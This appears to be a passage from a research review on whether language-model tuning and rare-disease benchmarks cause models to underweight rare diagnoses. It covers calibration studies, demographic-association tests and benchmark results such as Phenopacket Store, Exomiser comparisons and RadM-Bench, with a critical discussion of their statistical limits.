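| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT produced the largest change in all three models. DPO added four to six points in the Olmo models but subtracted three points in Tülu 3, another open model with published checkpoints.

Base models often fail to answer a question, so part of what SFT teaches is to reply with one word. Parikh therefore also measured the probabilities the models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the panel's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. OLMo 3.1 32B ranked it first in 68% of categories both before and after SFT, but the favourite's average share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%. This looks like the sharpening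 described earlier, but it happened in SFT, which doesn't involve comparing answers. A similar loss of probability for R would therefore not prove that preference tuning caused it.

Asking a model to name a tree is a bit like asking it to name a disease before giving it any findings. A patient's description should override the model's default answer, but Parikh's questions contain no such evidence, so they may exaggerate how strongly a default would affect a diagnosis.

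The favourite answer was also the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is more frequent than "carrot", but the models named "potato" in only four of 828 answers. If the same pattern holds for diseases, tuning could favour the textbook example over the condition that doctors see most often. Some textbook examples are rare diseases, which might then become more probable answers.

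Newer models often reason before they answer. Parikh tested 25 models with reasoning on and off, and 22 gave more typical answers with it on. In medicine, reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to weigh the clinical findings, so its net effect on rare diagnoses could be different.

### Confidence before and after tuning

Calibration is more directly relevant to how much weight a model gives a rare disease. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, for example, the confidence is 70%.

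More than 650 evaluations tested models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families on maths and trivia questions. Nearly all the base models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The instruction-tuned versions were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that actually came next. A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time could reduce its penalty by lowering its confidence, so training should remove such errors, provided the model can estimate its confidence before it begins to answer. SFT uses the same penalty, so it should also preserve calibration. RLHF and DPO use other objectives, which don't guarantee this.

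One of their experiments compares the base version of Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO version was clearly worse. Slocum and colleagues had found the same on multiple-choice questions with another tuned version of Mistral-7B. These results are the best evidence so far that preference tuning itself, not just tuning in general, distorts a model's probabilities, although both come from one small model.

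For the patient in the running example, overconfidence in C would mean underweighting R. If tuning raised C from 67% to 90%, R would have to fall from 33% to 10%. If the findings favoured R, overconfidence would underweight C instead, as with typicality bias.

The result may not fully carry over to patients. The theory predicts good calibration on questions that resemble the training text, but the patients described in medical text differ from those a clinic sees. Doctors tend to publish case reports about unusual patients, so a base model might overestimate R, and tuning that lowered R would then correct the error. Nakkiran and colleagues also measured calibration across whole sets of questions, which could hide underweighting in the few patients with informative findings.

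Reasoning also affects confidence, so an experiment that compared a base model's direct answers with a tuned model's reasoned ones would mix the effect of tuning with that of reasoning. When base models reasoned before answering maths problems, they became underconfident. Their most frequent answer was almost always right, but its lead over other answers was small. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on easy maths and overconfident on hard maths.

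### Cross-Care and the link between diseases and groups

An older study, *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), compares models before and after tuning, but it tests which demographic groups they associate with each of 89 diseases. The researchers wrote ten sentence templates, such as one saying that patients with a given disease are usually from a given group in America, and filled in every combination of disease and group. For each disease, they ranked the groups by the model's average logit for the sentences. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

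Cross-Care compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Official US figures by demographic group were available for only 15 of the diseases, including arthritis, asthma and diabetes. Across all the public models and four languages, τ between the models' rankings and those from the official figures never exceeded 0.33, and the median was −0.05.

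Base models did no better. Chen and colleagues also tested Pythia and Mamba, two model families trained only on a public text collection called The Pile, and found almost no relation between the models' rankings of the groups and the real rankings. For diseases that The Pile mentioned more, the models' rankings were no closer to how often each group appeared near the disease in that text. A base model's probabilities may reflect its training text imperfectly and real epidemiology hardly at all, which is another reason not to treat them as a correct baseline that tuning distorts.

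For Llama 2 70B, Chen and colleagues could compare several kinds of tuning. The SFT and DPO versions belong to the Tülu 2 family, the RLHF version is Meta's own chat model, and Meditron had extra pretraining on medical text. These are the results in English:

| Version of Llama 2 70B | Similarity to base, race and ethnicity | Similarity to base, gender | Agreement with US data, race and ethnicity | Agreement with US data, gender |
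|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | | | −0.17 | −0.60 |
| SFT | 0.98 | 0.85 | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.98 | 0.79 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| RLHF chat | 0.91 | 0.77 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| Meditron | 0.95 | 0.79 | −0.14 | −0.20 |

SFT and DPO barely changed the rankings for race and ethnicity, while RLHF and medical pretraining changed them somewhat more. These results don't establish that RLHF is more disruptive than DPO, because Meta and the Tülu team used different training data as well as different methods, and Meditron changed the rankings without any preference data. The rankings for gender moved further from the base model in every version, and DPO added only a little to SFT's change.

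Rankings can change noticeably even when the similarity is 0.98. The base model ranked Black people first for 70 of the 89 diseases, and the DPO version did so for 54. Six groups form 15 pairs, so swapping the top two groups for one disease lowers its τ by 2/15. If that swap happened in 16 diseases and nothing else changed, the average τ would fall by only 0.024. In a study of rare diseases, an average over all diseases might likewise look stable even if a few had changed a great deal.

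The gender scores cover two groups and 15 diseases, so a score of −0.60 means that the base model ranked the sexes correctly for three diseases, and 0.33 means that the RLHF model did so for ten. That is only one more than a model would get right by always answering "men". In Chinese, the base model put men first for 88 of the 89 diseases, and the RLHF model put non-binary people first for 88. No plausible fact about disease would justify this switch, so tuning can evidently change medical associations for reasons unrelated to medicine.

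*Cross-Care* measures which group a model links to a disease, but doesn't directly measure how much probability the model gives the disease. A model could halve its probability for every rare disease without changing any of these group rankings. The 15 diseases with official data are also mostly common, so they can't be used to check the model's base rates for rare diseases.

### Medical calculations

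In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MedCalc, a set of more than 1,000 clinical calculations. Each model had 20 attempts at each calculation and got credit if any of them was right.

The base version scored higher than the tuned one in six of the eight pairs. Llama 3 70B scored 52% before tuning and 45% after, and Kimi K2, a much larger model, scored 76% and 70%. In the category labelled "diagnosis", all eight base models scored higher, with Kimi K2 at 97% before tuning and 68% after. These tasks are calculations, however, so the result does not show that base models are better at naming diseases.

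The comparison also favoured the base models, because Munjal and colleagues made them begin their attempts with different words but took 20 ordinary random samples from the tuned models. Forced variety is an advantage when any correct attempt earns credit. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try the same method on the tuned models, and they make no claim about which part of tuning was responsible.

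The data may also contain an error. The base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories, although the models are unrelated. Without those two pairs, the base models lead in four of the remaining six.

### SFT and DPO on clinical tasks

Researchers have often used SFT for diagnosis. The scoping review *Large language models for disease diagnosis* counts 49 studies that applied it to medical texts and 43 that combined texts with images. Comparisons with preference tuning are less common. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) made one in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, training Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v2 first with SFT and then with DPO on the same examples.

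| Task and measure | Llama 3: start, SFT, DPO | Mistral: start, SFT, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions on diagnosis and treatment (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Recognising urinary tract infections (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Choosing who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Judging how urgent a message is (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |
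| Summarising discharge notes (rating out of 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it. DPO helped most on the exam questions and on choosing who should reply. It made little difference to recognising urinary tract infections, where SFT had already brought both models close to a perfect score. The summary results are weaker evidence, because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred examples and graded the results.

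The exam questions come closest to diagnosis. Savage and colleagues took questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and removed the answer options so that the models had to produce their own answers. They trained on 4,095 questions and tested on 410, and at least two physicians graded every answer. DPO produced a statistically significant improvement in both models. Preference tuning can therefore make a model more accurate on clinical questions, so it does not always harm diagnosis.

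Both starting models, though, were instruction-tuned releases rather than base models, and Chen and colleagues list DPO and PPO among the methods used for the Llama 3 release. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of a further, medical round of DPO. Some of the gain from SFT may also come from learning the form of answer the graders expected.

For each exam question, the preferred answer was the one in the answer key and the rejected answer was a wrong option chosen at random, so typicality bias among raters could not have affected these pairs. A disease could still lose probability if it appeared more often as a wrong option than as the right answer, but that would depend on how the examiners wrote their questions. Savage and colleagues also tried β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Most of these are above the range that Slocum and colleagues call typical, and higher values would limit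 any exaggeration of the preferences.

An overall gain in accuracy could hide a loss on rare diseases. Suppose 41 of the 410 test questions had a rare disease as the answer, and after SFT Llama 3 got 28% of both these and the other questions right. After DPO it got 36% right overall, or about 148 questions. It could have reached that total by getting 142 of the 369 other questions right but only 6 of the 41 rare-disease questions. Accuracy on rare diseases would have fallen from 28% to 15%, while accuracy on the other questions rose to 38%.

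A researcher could check this with fairly little work by labeling each exam question according to how common the correct disease is, then comparing the SFT and DPO versions. Savage and colleagues published both the graded answers and the tuned models. But with so few rare cases, a fall from 11 correct answers to 6 could easily be chance, so a convincing test would need many more rare cases.

Such a test should also present each case in several wordings. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) reworded 200 medical questions without changing their meaning and gave them to 16 open models, some general and some medical. Rewording could change a model's answer, and the medical models were not consistently more stable than general ones of the same family and size. If a test used only one description of a patient, and the model answered R before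 tuning and C afterwards, the change might reflect a sensitivity to wording that both versions share.

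## Benchmarks made only of rare diseases

Most tests of how well language models diagnose rare diseases include no patients with common ones. Researchers take patients who turned out to have a rare disease, describe their findings to a model and count how often it names the right disease. Top-1 accuracy in these tests runs from almost zero to more than 80%, depending on the model, the diseases and how much the description reveals. Models have improved a lot since 2024. But a test like this can't measure how a model weighs a rare disease against a common one, because the common one is never the right answer.

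### Pooled results from 15 studies

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, searched six databases for studies from January 2020 to February 2026. Fifteen studies qualified, with 19 results covering a total of 39,529 cases. The pooled top-1 accuracy was 43.3% (95% confidence interval 35.1% to 51.6%).

That average is a poor guide to how any particular model performs. The individual results ranged from 19.3% to 82%, and almost all of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance (I² = 99.6%).

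Some of the variation came from the kind of system. The eleven results for models working alone averaged 35.4%. The other eight averaged 52.5% and came from models that could look things up, worked through a case in several steps or had extra training for the task. The two groups were tested on different cases, so the gap is hard to interpret. Four studies provide better evidence because they tested a system with and without such help on the same benchmark. Accuracy was higher with the help in all four, by between 4.5 and 36 percentage points.

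The choice of benchmark affected accuracy even more. Pooled accuracy was 52.0% on RareBench, which combines cases from several sources, and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, a public collection of structured records that curators extracted from published case reports. Nguyen and colleagues point to the mix of diseases as a reason for the gap. About 53% of the diseases they could classify in the Phenopacket Store affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 29% in RareBench.

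Rarity is probably only part of the explanation. A third benchmark, MAC Medline, has about the same share of these very rare diseases as RareBench, yet models working alone scored 16% to 20% on it, against 32% to 46% on RareBench. MAC Medline has one patient per disease, while RareBench has several. Two of the six RareBench results also came from systems with extra help, but neither Phenopacket Store result did. Nguyen and colleagues could find a prevalence for only about half of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store.

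All 19 results were rated at high risk of bias. In 18 of them, the model might have seen the test cases during training. None of the studies tested a model prospectively on new patients.

### Exomiser and the 5,213 published cases

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) reported one of the low results on the Phenopacket Store in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*. They gave seven models 5,213 patient records covering 378 genetic diseases. Each record lists the signs, symptoms and test results that doctors observed or ruled out, using terms from a standard vocabulary, the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). A program turned each record into a prompt by filling in a template with the patient's sex, age at onset, age at last examination, and findings. The prompt left out the diagnosis and all genetic results.

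Each model returned a ranked list of diseases. A second program matched each name to an entry in Mondo, a catalogue of diseases and their synonyms. Because nobody could identify a genetic subtype from the findings alone, the program also accepted a more general name, so "geleophysic dysplasia" counted as correct for geleophysic dysplasia 2.

Reese and colleagues compared the language models with Exomiser, an established tool that matches a patient's findings to stored descriptions of diseases. Exomiser normally uses the patient's genome as well, but they gave it only the findings.

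| System | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, findings only | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| MedFound-176B | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.25% |

The best of the seven models was o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The team includes developers of Exomiser, but the automatic scoring left little room for them to favour it.

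MedFound's score is probably a poor measure of its knowledge of rare diseases. In a preprint of the study, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) say that they could not get the version with diagnostic fine-tuning, and a model without that training may fail to produce a usable list.

In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) used the same program to write prompts describing 4,917 patients in ten languages. GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 19.9% of cases in English, and in 16.9% (Japanese) to 20.6% (Dutch) of cases in the other nine languages. The figure was 18% in Czech, which accounts for about 1% of web pages, compared with 43% for English. The language of the prompt therefore explains little of the low scores.

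In the English part of the ten-language results, GPT-4o left the right disease off its list in 69% of cases, far more often than it ranked the disease below first place. But the lists were short, averaging between five and six diseases across both models and all ten languages. If the lists in the Exomiser comparison were similar, the top-10 scores favoured Exomiser, which could fill all ten places. Top-1 accuracy is the fairer comparison.

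### Newer models on similar cases

More recent models do better on the same collection, though mostly on its less rare diseases. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, drew 2,000 records from a larger version of the Phenopacket Store and separated the diseases by prevalence. They call a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000, a looser definition than the one in a million that Nguyen and colleagues use. These are some of the top-1 results:

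| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Exomiser, findings only | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| The team's own matching tool | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The small models came fairly close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the less rare diseases but were far behind on the ultra-rare ones. A few diseases with many patients account for part of this gap. When Jiang, Fu and colleagues averaged over diseases, the small models were two to six times as accurate on less rare diseases as on ultra-rare ones, compared with roughly nine to 25 times when averaging over patients. The benefit of reasoning is also smaller than it looks, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned no answer for some of the harder cases with reasoning on. On the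 ultra-rare cases that it answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 points.

Scores can be much higher on other cases. *RareLens* (2026) reports top-1 accuracy on 8,567 cases at the first visit and again with follow-up information. GPT-5, which newer OpenAI models have since overtaken, scored 57.1% and 81.0%. A model built for rare diseases scored 65.5% and 88.4%.

Whether models have overtaken tools like Exomiser depends on the scoring. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Exomiser in both prevalence groups, but in that test Exomiser ranked genes while the models ranked diseases, and Exomiser scored much lower than the 35.5% that Reese and colleagues had found. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, reran the 5,213 cases with RaDaR, a model they had trained on rare diseases. Its top-5 accuracy was 48.2%,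 higher than that of every other model and tool they tried, including Exomiser. In the original study, though, Exomiser's top-5 accuracy must have been between its top-3 score of 46.3% and its top-10 score of 58.5%. By that scoring, RaDaR is at most 1.9 percentage points ahead and probably behind.

The tools have an advantage of their own on these cases. Curators used the same case reports to create the test records and to write the disease descriptions that the tools search. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, found that for 74.6% of the patients, the description of the right disease cites the paper that the patient came from. When they removed every link between a disease and a finding that was supported only by that paper, the top-1 accuracy of Phenomizer, another matching tool, fell from 44.8% to 12.2%.

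The lower figure is probably too low. For about a fifth of patients, the correction deletes the entire description of the disease, so the tool has nothing to match. A clinic that saw the next patient with that disease would still have the paper's information. But Exomiser may well have benefited from the same overlap, and its 12-point lead over o1-preview is small compared with the 33 points that Phenomizer lost. The models may have had a similar advantage if the case reports were in their training data, and it is harder to remove a paper from a trained model.

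Benchmarks that start from disease descriptions instead of patients may favour the tools even more. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the cases in *GraphRareBench* by taking a few findings from a disease's HPO description and making most of them less specific. Each system ranked a fixed list of candidate diseases, typically 69. They scored the systems by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across cases of 1 for ranking the right disease first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. LIRICAL, a tool that combines likelihood ratios for the findings, scored 0.50 and Exomiser 0.32, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.25.

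### Missing knowledge, lost detail and unmatched names

A model can miss a rare disease because it has learned little about that disease. The poor results of small models on ultra-rare diseases fit this explanation, since a small model can store fewer facts. Jiang, Fu and colleagues compared less rare and ultra-rare diseases that appear equally often in text, and the gap between the two groups remained. But they had too few matched pairs to rule out that the models were trained on less text about the rarer diseases.

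The case descriptions may also leave out information a doctor would need. Chen, Zhou and colleagues gave RaDaR the full records of patients from several hospitals, and then only lists of standard terms for the findings. Top-5 accuracy fell from 66.9% to 35.1% at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and by 44 and 29 points at two other hospitals. When the team reviewed individual cases, they found that the lists contained mistakes and lacked key information. RaDaR had been trained on ordinary clinical text, so the unfamiliar format may also have lowered its accuracy. Even so, this is good evidence that models score lower on the Phenopacket Store's term lists than they would on full notes.

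Case descriptions can also make diagnosis too easy by matching the textbook more closely than most real patients do. In a preprint, Reese and colleagues contrast o1-preview's top-10 accuracy of 36.8% with an earlier study of 63 genetic conditions, in which models reached 81% to 89% on "textbook-like" descriptions.

*MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested open models on 145 hospital patients with rare diseases. Most patients had at least one finding in common with the standard description of their disease, so the study concludes that most failures came from an inability to rank the right disease above other conditions, not from missing information. Such an inability sounds like underweighting, but the study's argument for it is weak. One shared finding, such as fatigue, may fit hundreds of diseases, and a patient can have it and still lack the findings that would justify ranking the right disease high.

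Some answers are counted as wrong only because the disease name was not matched. In the Exomiser comparison, 6% of the diseases that models listed had no match in Mondo. In the ten-language study, the figure ranged from 1.6% to 16.0%. It was highest for Meditron3 in Chinese and Japanese, partly because the model sometimes did not answer in English as instructed. Cruder methods, such as comparing spelling, are more likely to cause this error. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 176 plots from the television series *House M.D.* and scored answers by how similar their spelling was to the answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 38.6%. This method could easily reject "Riley-Day syndrome" when the answer key has "hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy, type III", although they are the same disease.

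Exposure to the test cases in training would raise scores. Chimirri and colleagues think both of their models probably had access to some of the published cases. But memorization can't explain all of the successes, because models also do well on private records. Two general models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, each included the right disease in their top five for about 62% of 211 unpublished records from Peking Union.

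### Why these scores can't measure underweighting

Even with all of these problems fixed, the scores would not reveal underweighting. As in the earlier example of a test made up only of patients with R, a model that always named a rare disease would lose no points for doing so. Some prompts encourage such answers. Chimirri and colleagues told the models that each patient had a genetic disease, and Zhong and colleagues asked only for rare diseases.

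These benchmarks can even penalise a model for using base rates correctly. Suppose disease A affects 1 person in 50,000 and disease B affects 1 in 1,000,000, and a patient's findings are ten times more probable under B. In the general population, the odds of B against A are

$$\frac{1/1{,}000{,}000}{1/50{,}000} \times 10 = \frac{1}{2}$$

so a good diagnostician puts A first. If a benchmark has equal numbers of patients with A and B, the odds among its patients with these findings are 10 to 1 in favour of B. A model that sensibly puts A first would be wrong about ten of every 11 of them.

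Real benchmarks are skewed in this way. Among the patients in the Phenopacket Store whose disease has a known prevalence, Jiang, Fu and colleagues count 4,780 with ultra-rare diseases and only 1,167 with less rare ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 49.5% on the less rare diseases to 22.4% on the ultra-rare ones, and some of that fall could reflect a reasonable preference for the more common of two rare diseases. The team's tool, which matches findings to descriptions and ignores prevalence, fell only from 31.4% to 25.6%. This comparison is uncertain because the tool's score on ultra-rare diseases could be as low as 5.2% under a stricter correction for shared sources.

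Testing only on rare diseases also makes the models' stated confidence hard to interpret. Jiang, Fu and colleagues found that models were badly overconfident on ultra-rare diseases, but this doesn't prove that the models underweight those diseases, because the researchers selected the patients by their final diagnosis. In the running example, a perfectly calibrated model gives the common disease C a probability of 67%. If a researcher tests it only on patients who have the rare disease R, it will be 67% confident in C and wrong every time.

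A model can also rank a plausible alternative above the right answer without making a weighting error. Guo and colleagues found that in 43.7% of the cases where DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the right disease in its top ten, it ranked at least one closely related disease higher. The prompts contained at most four findings, most of them deliberately vague, so several diseases may have fit equally well.

Reese and colleagues published all the prompts and responses, so a researcher could look up how common each wrongly named disease is. If these diseases were usually more common than the correct diagnoses, that would suggest a bias toward common diseases, although correct use of base rates would produce some of the same pattern. To test whether preference tuning adds to this bias, the researcher could give the same records to Olmo 3 before and after DPO and compare the wrong answers.

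## Common and rare cases in the same test: RadM-Bench and stepwise vignettes

A test that includes both common and rare diseases can show whether models do worse on the rare ones. The results so far depend on where the cases come from. Most models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in published teaching cases, but most scored lower on rare diseases in routine hospital cases when they had only the patient's history. All the models were already tuned, so these results can't show what effect tuning had.

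### The two halves of RadM-Bench

The clearest contrast comes from RadM-Bench, a set of 720 radiology cases that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*. Half are English teaching cases from Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's online archive. The other half are routine cases from a Chinese teaching hospital, with histories in Chinese. Each half has 40 cases from each of nine specialties. Rare diseases make up 45.6% of the teaching cases (164 of 360) but only 8.6% of the routine ones (31 of 360).

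Ten models, since superseded, each gave five ranked diagnoses per case. Two radiologists, who did not know which model had answered, gave each diagnosis one point for the right class of disease, two if it also had the right location or cause, and three if it had both. Wu and colleagues multiplied the points by 1.0 for a diagnosis in first place, 0.8 for second, and so on down to 0.2 for fifth, and took the highest product as the model's score for the case. A complete diagnosis therefore earns 3 in first place and 0.6 in fifth, and a first-place diagnosis with only the right class of disease earns 1. A gap in scores between common and rare diseases could reflect how specific the answers were as well as how high they ranked.

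When given only the history in the teaching cases, nine of the ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones. OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60 on rare diseases and 0.37 on common ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking 0.62 and 0.43, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B 0.20 and 0.15. The exception was MedGemma-4B, which averaged 0.23 on rare diseases and 0.26 on common ones. When the models also saw images that radiologists had selected, all ten scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones.

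These are the average scores on the routine cases:

| Model | History alone: common, rare | With images: common, rare |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.58, 0.61 | 0.76, 1.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54, 0.57 | 0.75, 1.01 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.56, 0.92 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.53, 0.41 | 0.80, 1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.56, 0.32 | 0.76, 1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | common higher | 0.71, 0.67 |
| InternVL3-78B | common higher | 0.76, 0.67 |
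| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | common higher | 0.53, 0.19 |
| InternVL3-8B | common higher | 0.56, 0.55 |
| MedGemma-4B | common higher | 0.46, 0.20 |

With the history alone, seven of the ten models scored higher on common diseases. With images, the models split evenly.

### How much could be chance

The 31 rare cases in the routine set are too few to establish a reversal. If a model went from missing one of them completely to ranking the full correct diagnosis first, its average on rare diseases would rise by about 0.10. The gap for Gemini 2 Flash is 0.12, only slightly larger than the effect of that one case.

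Wu and colleagues publish confidence intervals for averages over all 360 routine cases. A rough calculation from these gives a margin of error of about 0.3 for each gap with the history alone, larger than any of the five gaps in the table. With images the margin is nearly 0.4, about the size of the gaps for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking. The teaching set has many more rare cases, so the margin is smaller, at about 0.2, and o3's gap of 0.23 slightly exceeds it.

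The count of seven models out of ten adds little evidence. Ten fair coin flips give at least seven heads about one time in six, and the models' results are less independent than coin flips because all ten models answered the same 31 cases.

### How a case gets into a teaching archive

If the reversal is real, the choice of cases is a likely reason. A rare disease with classic findings is instructive enough to publish as a teaching case, but a common disease probably needs something more, such as an unusual presentation. An archive like this would therefore contain fairly easy cases of rare diseases and fairly hard cases of common ones.

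The scores for o3 fit the second half of this explanation. With the history alone, it did about equally well on rare diseases in both sets (0.60 and 0.61), but much worse on common diseases in the teaching set than in the routine set (0.37 and 0.58). Its advantage on rare teaching cases so came entirely from weaker results on the common ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking fits both halves, since its score on rare diseases was also much lower in the routine set. However, the routine histories were about twice as long (a median of 76 words, compared with 39), which may have made the common diseases there easier to recognise.

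Wu and colleagues also suggest that the teaching cases are more like textbook descriptions. *MIMIC-RD* gives similar evidence, because models did much worse on rare diseases from real hospital notes than earlier work had reported.

Another possible explanation is that the models saw the cases during training. Eurorad's cases have been online for years, and researchers often use them as test material. In *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested open models on 1,933 of them. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* counts 109 studies that tested language models on radiology cases. Of these, 71 used public cases, and none reworded them.

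However, exposure would tend to raise scores on all the teaching cases, so it would have to help more with rare diseases to produce a gap in their favour. That is plausible, since one published case may be a large share of a model's training data on a rare disease. The stronger commercial models' results are consistent with exposure. With images, o3 scored 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the routine ones. But InternVL3-78B, an open model from Shanghai, scored 0.48 on the teaching cases and 0.75 on the routine ones, though it may well have been trained on the same archive. Wu and colleagues did not test for memorisation. The routine cases are now public too, in the *RadM-Bench* dataset, so later models may have been trained on both sets.

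### Different lists, languages and hospitals

Wu and colleagues also defined "rare" differently in the two halves. For the teaching cases, they used the catalogue of the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), a US patient organisation. NORD's *You Can Get Help With Rare Diseases* mentions reports on more than 1,200 diseases. For the routine cases, they used China's official catalogue, which has only 207. According to *Trends, lag and characteristics of rare disease drug approval*, a disease can enter China's catalogue only if it is uncommon and severe, doctors have a clear way to diagnose it, and there is an affordable treatment or, failing that, a national research programme.

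Some diseases that NORD lists as rare therefore probably count as common in the routine set, which should make the common group slightly harder. The requirement for a clear diagnostic method should make the rare group easier. Both effects would favour rare diseases in the routine set, so the difference in lists is unlikely to explain why models did worse on them. The dataset includes the correct diagnoses, so a researcher could check this by labelling all 720 cases from a single list.

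Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, translate the routine histories into English to test the effect of language. All ten models scored lower on the translations, and nine of the drops were statistically significant. The average score for o3 fell from 0.59 to 0.40. Chinese input was evidently not what limited the models' scores overall, although the translation may have lost information.

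We can learn little about rare diseases from this test, because they make up so few of the cases. If translation had raised the average score on rare diseases by 0.3, the overall average would have risen by less than 0.03. So the models could still be worse at recognising rare diseases from Chinese terms. Another limitation is that all the routine cases came from one hospital, whose patients and record-keeping may differ from those elsewhere.

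### What the images changed

The effect of adding images is easier to interpret, because the patients, the list of rare diseases, the language and the hospital all stayed the same. On the 31 rare routine cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking's score rose from 0.32 with the history alone to 1.20 with images. On the common cases, it rose only from 0.56 to 0.76. With images, five models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones.

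These five models had evidently learned about many of the rare diseases they missed, because they ranked them high once they had better evidence. Ranking those diseases lower before that may have been reasonable. In a hospital where fewer than one case in ten is rare, a model given a vague history should usually rank a common disease first. Even a model that weighed the evidence perfectly could therefore score lower on rare diseases than on common ones with the history alone, and equally well on both once it had the images.

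The same model would score worse on the teaching set for using hospital base rates, because nearly half of the cases there are rare. A model that had read many teaching cases might also have learned that cases written in this style tend to have unusual answers. Its expectation of more rare diseases would then be correct for the archive but not for a clinic. This is speculative, but it is another reason not to treat the teaching scores as evidence that models give rare diseases enough weight.

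### COPD and relapsing polychondritis, step by step

*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, by Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), also compares models' answers before and after they receive more information. It covers a common disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which affects about 380 million people worldwide, and a rare one, relapsing polychondritis, an autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage and can affect several organs. Wang and colleagues took 28 published cases of each from a Chinese database and rewrote the histories in language closer to a patient's own.

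Four Chinese models first saw only the history and listed three diagnoses in order. They then received the physical examination and test results and gave a final diagnosis. This is the number of correct answers out of 28:

| Model | COPD: first on list | COPD: final | Polychondritis: first on list | Polychondritis: anywhere on list | Polychondritis: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25 | 26 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
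| Doubao 1.5 | 23 | 25 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25 | 26 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 25 | 23 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Whenever a model included COPD on its list, it put COPD first. Relapsing polychondritis was usually missing from the list. DeepSeek-V3 listed it in only 12 cases but gave it as the final diagnosis in 20, so in at least eight cases the model diagnosed a disease it had not listed. Doubao did the same in at least ten cases, even though the prompt told both models to base the final diagnosis on their list. As with the radiology images, a disease's absence from the first list did not mean that the model could not identify it.

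The extra information seems to have helped much more with relapsing polychondritis than with COPD, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference in improvement between the two diseases was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the models could improve by at most five cases on COPD. Wang and colleagues also ran each prompt only once.

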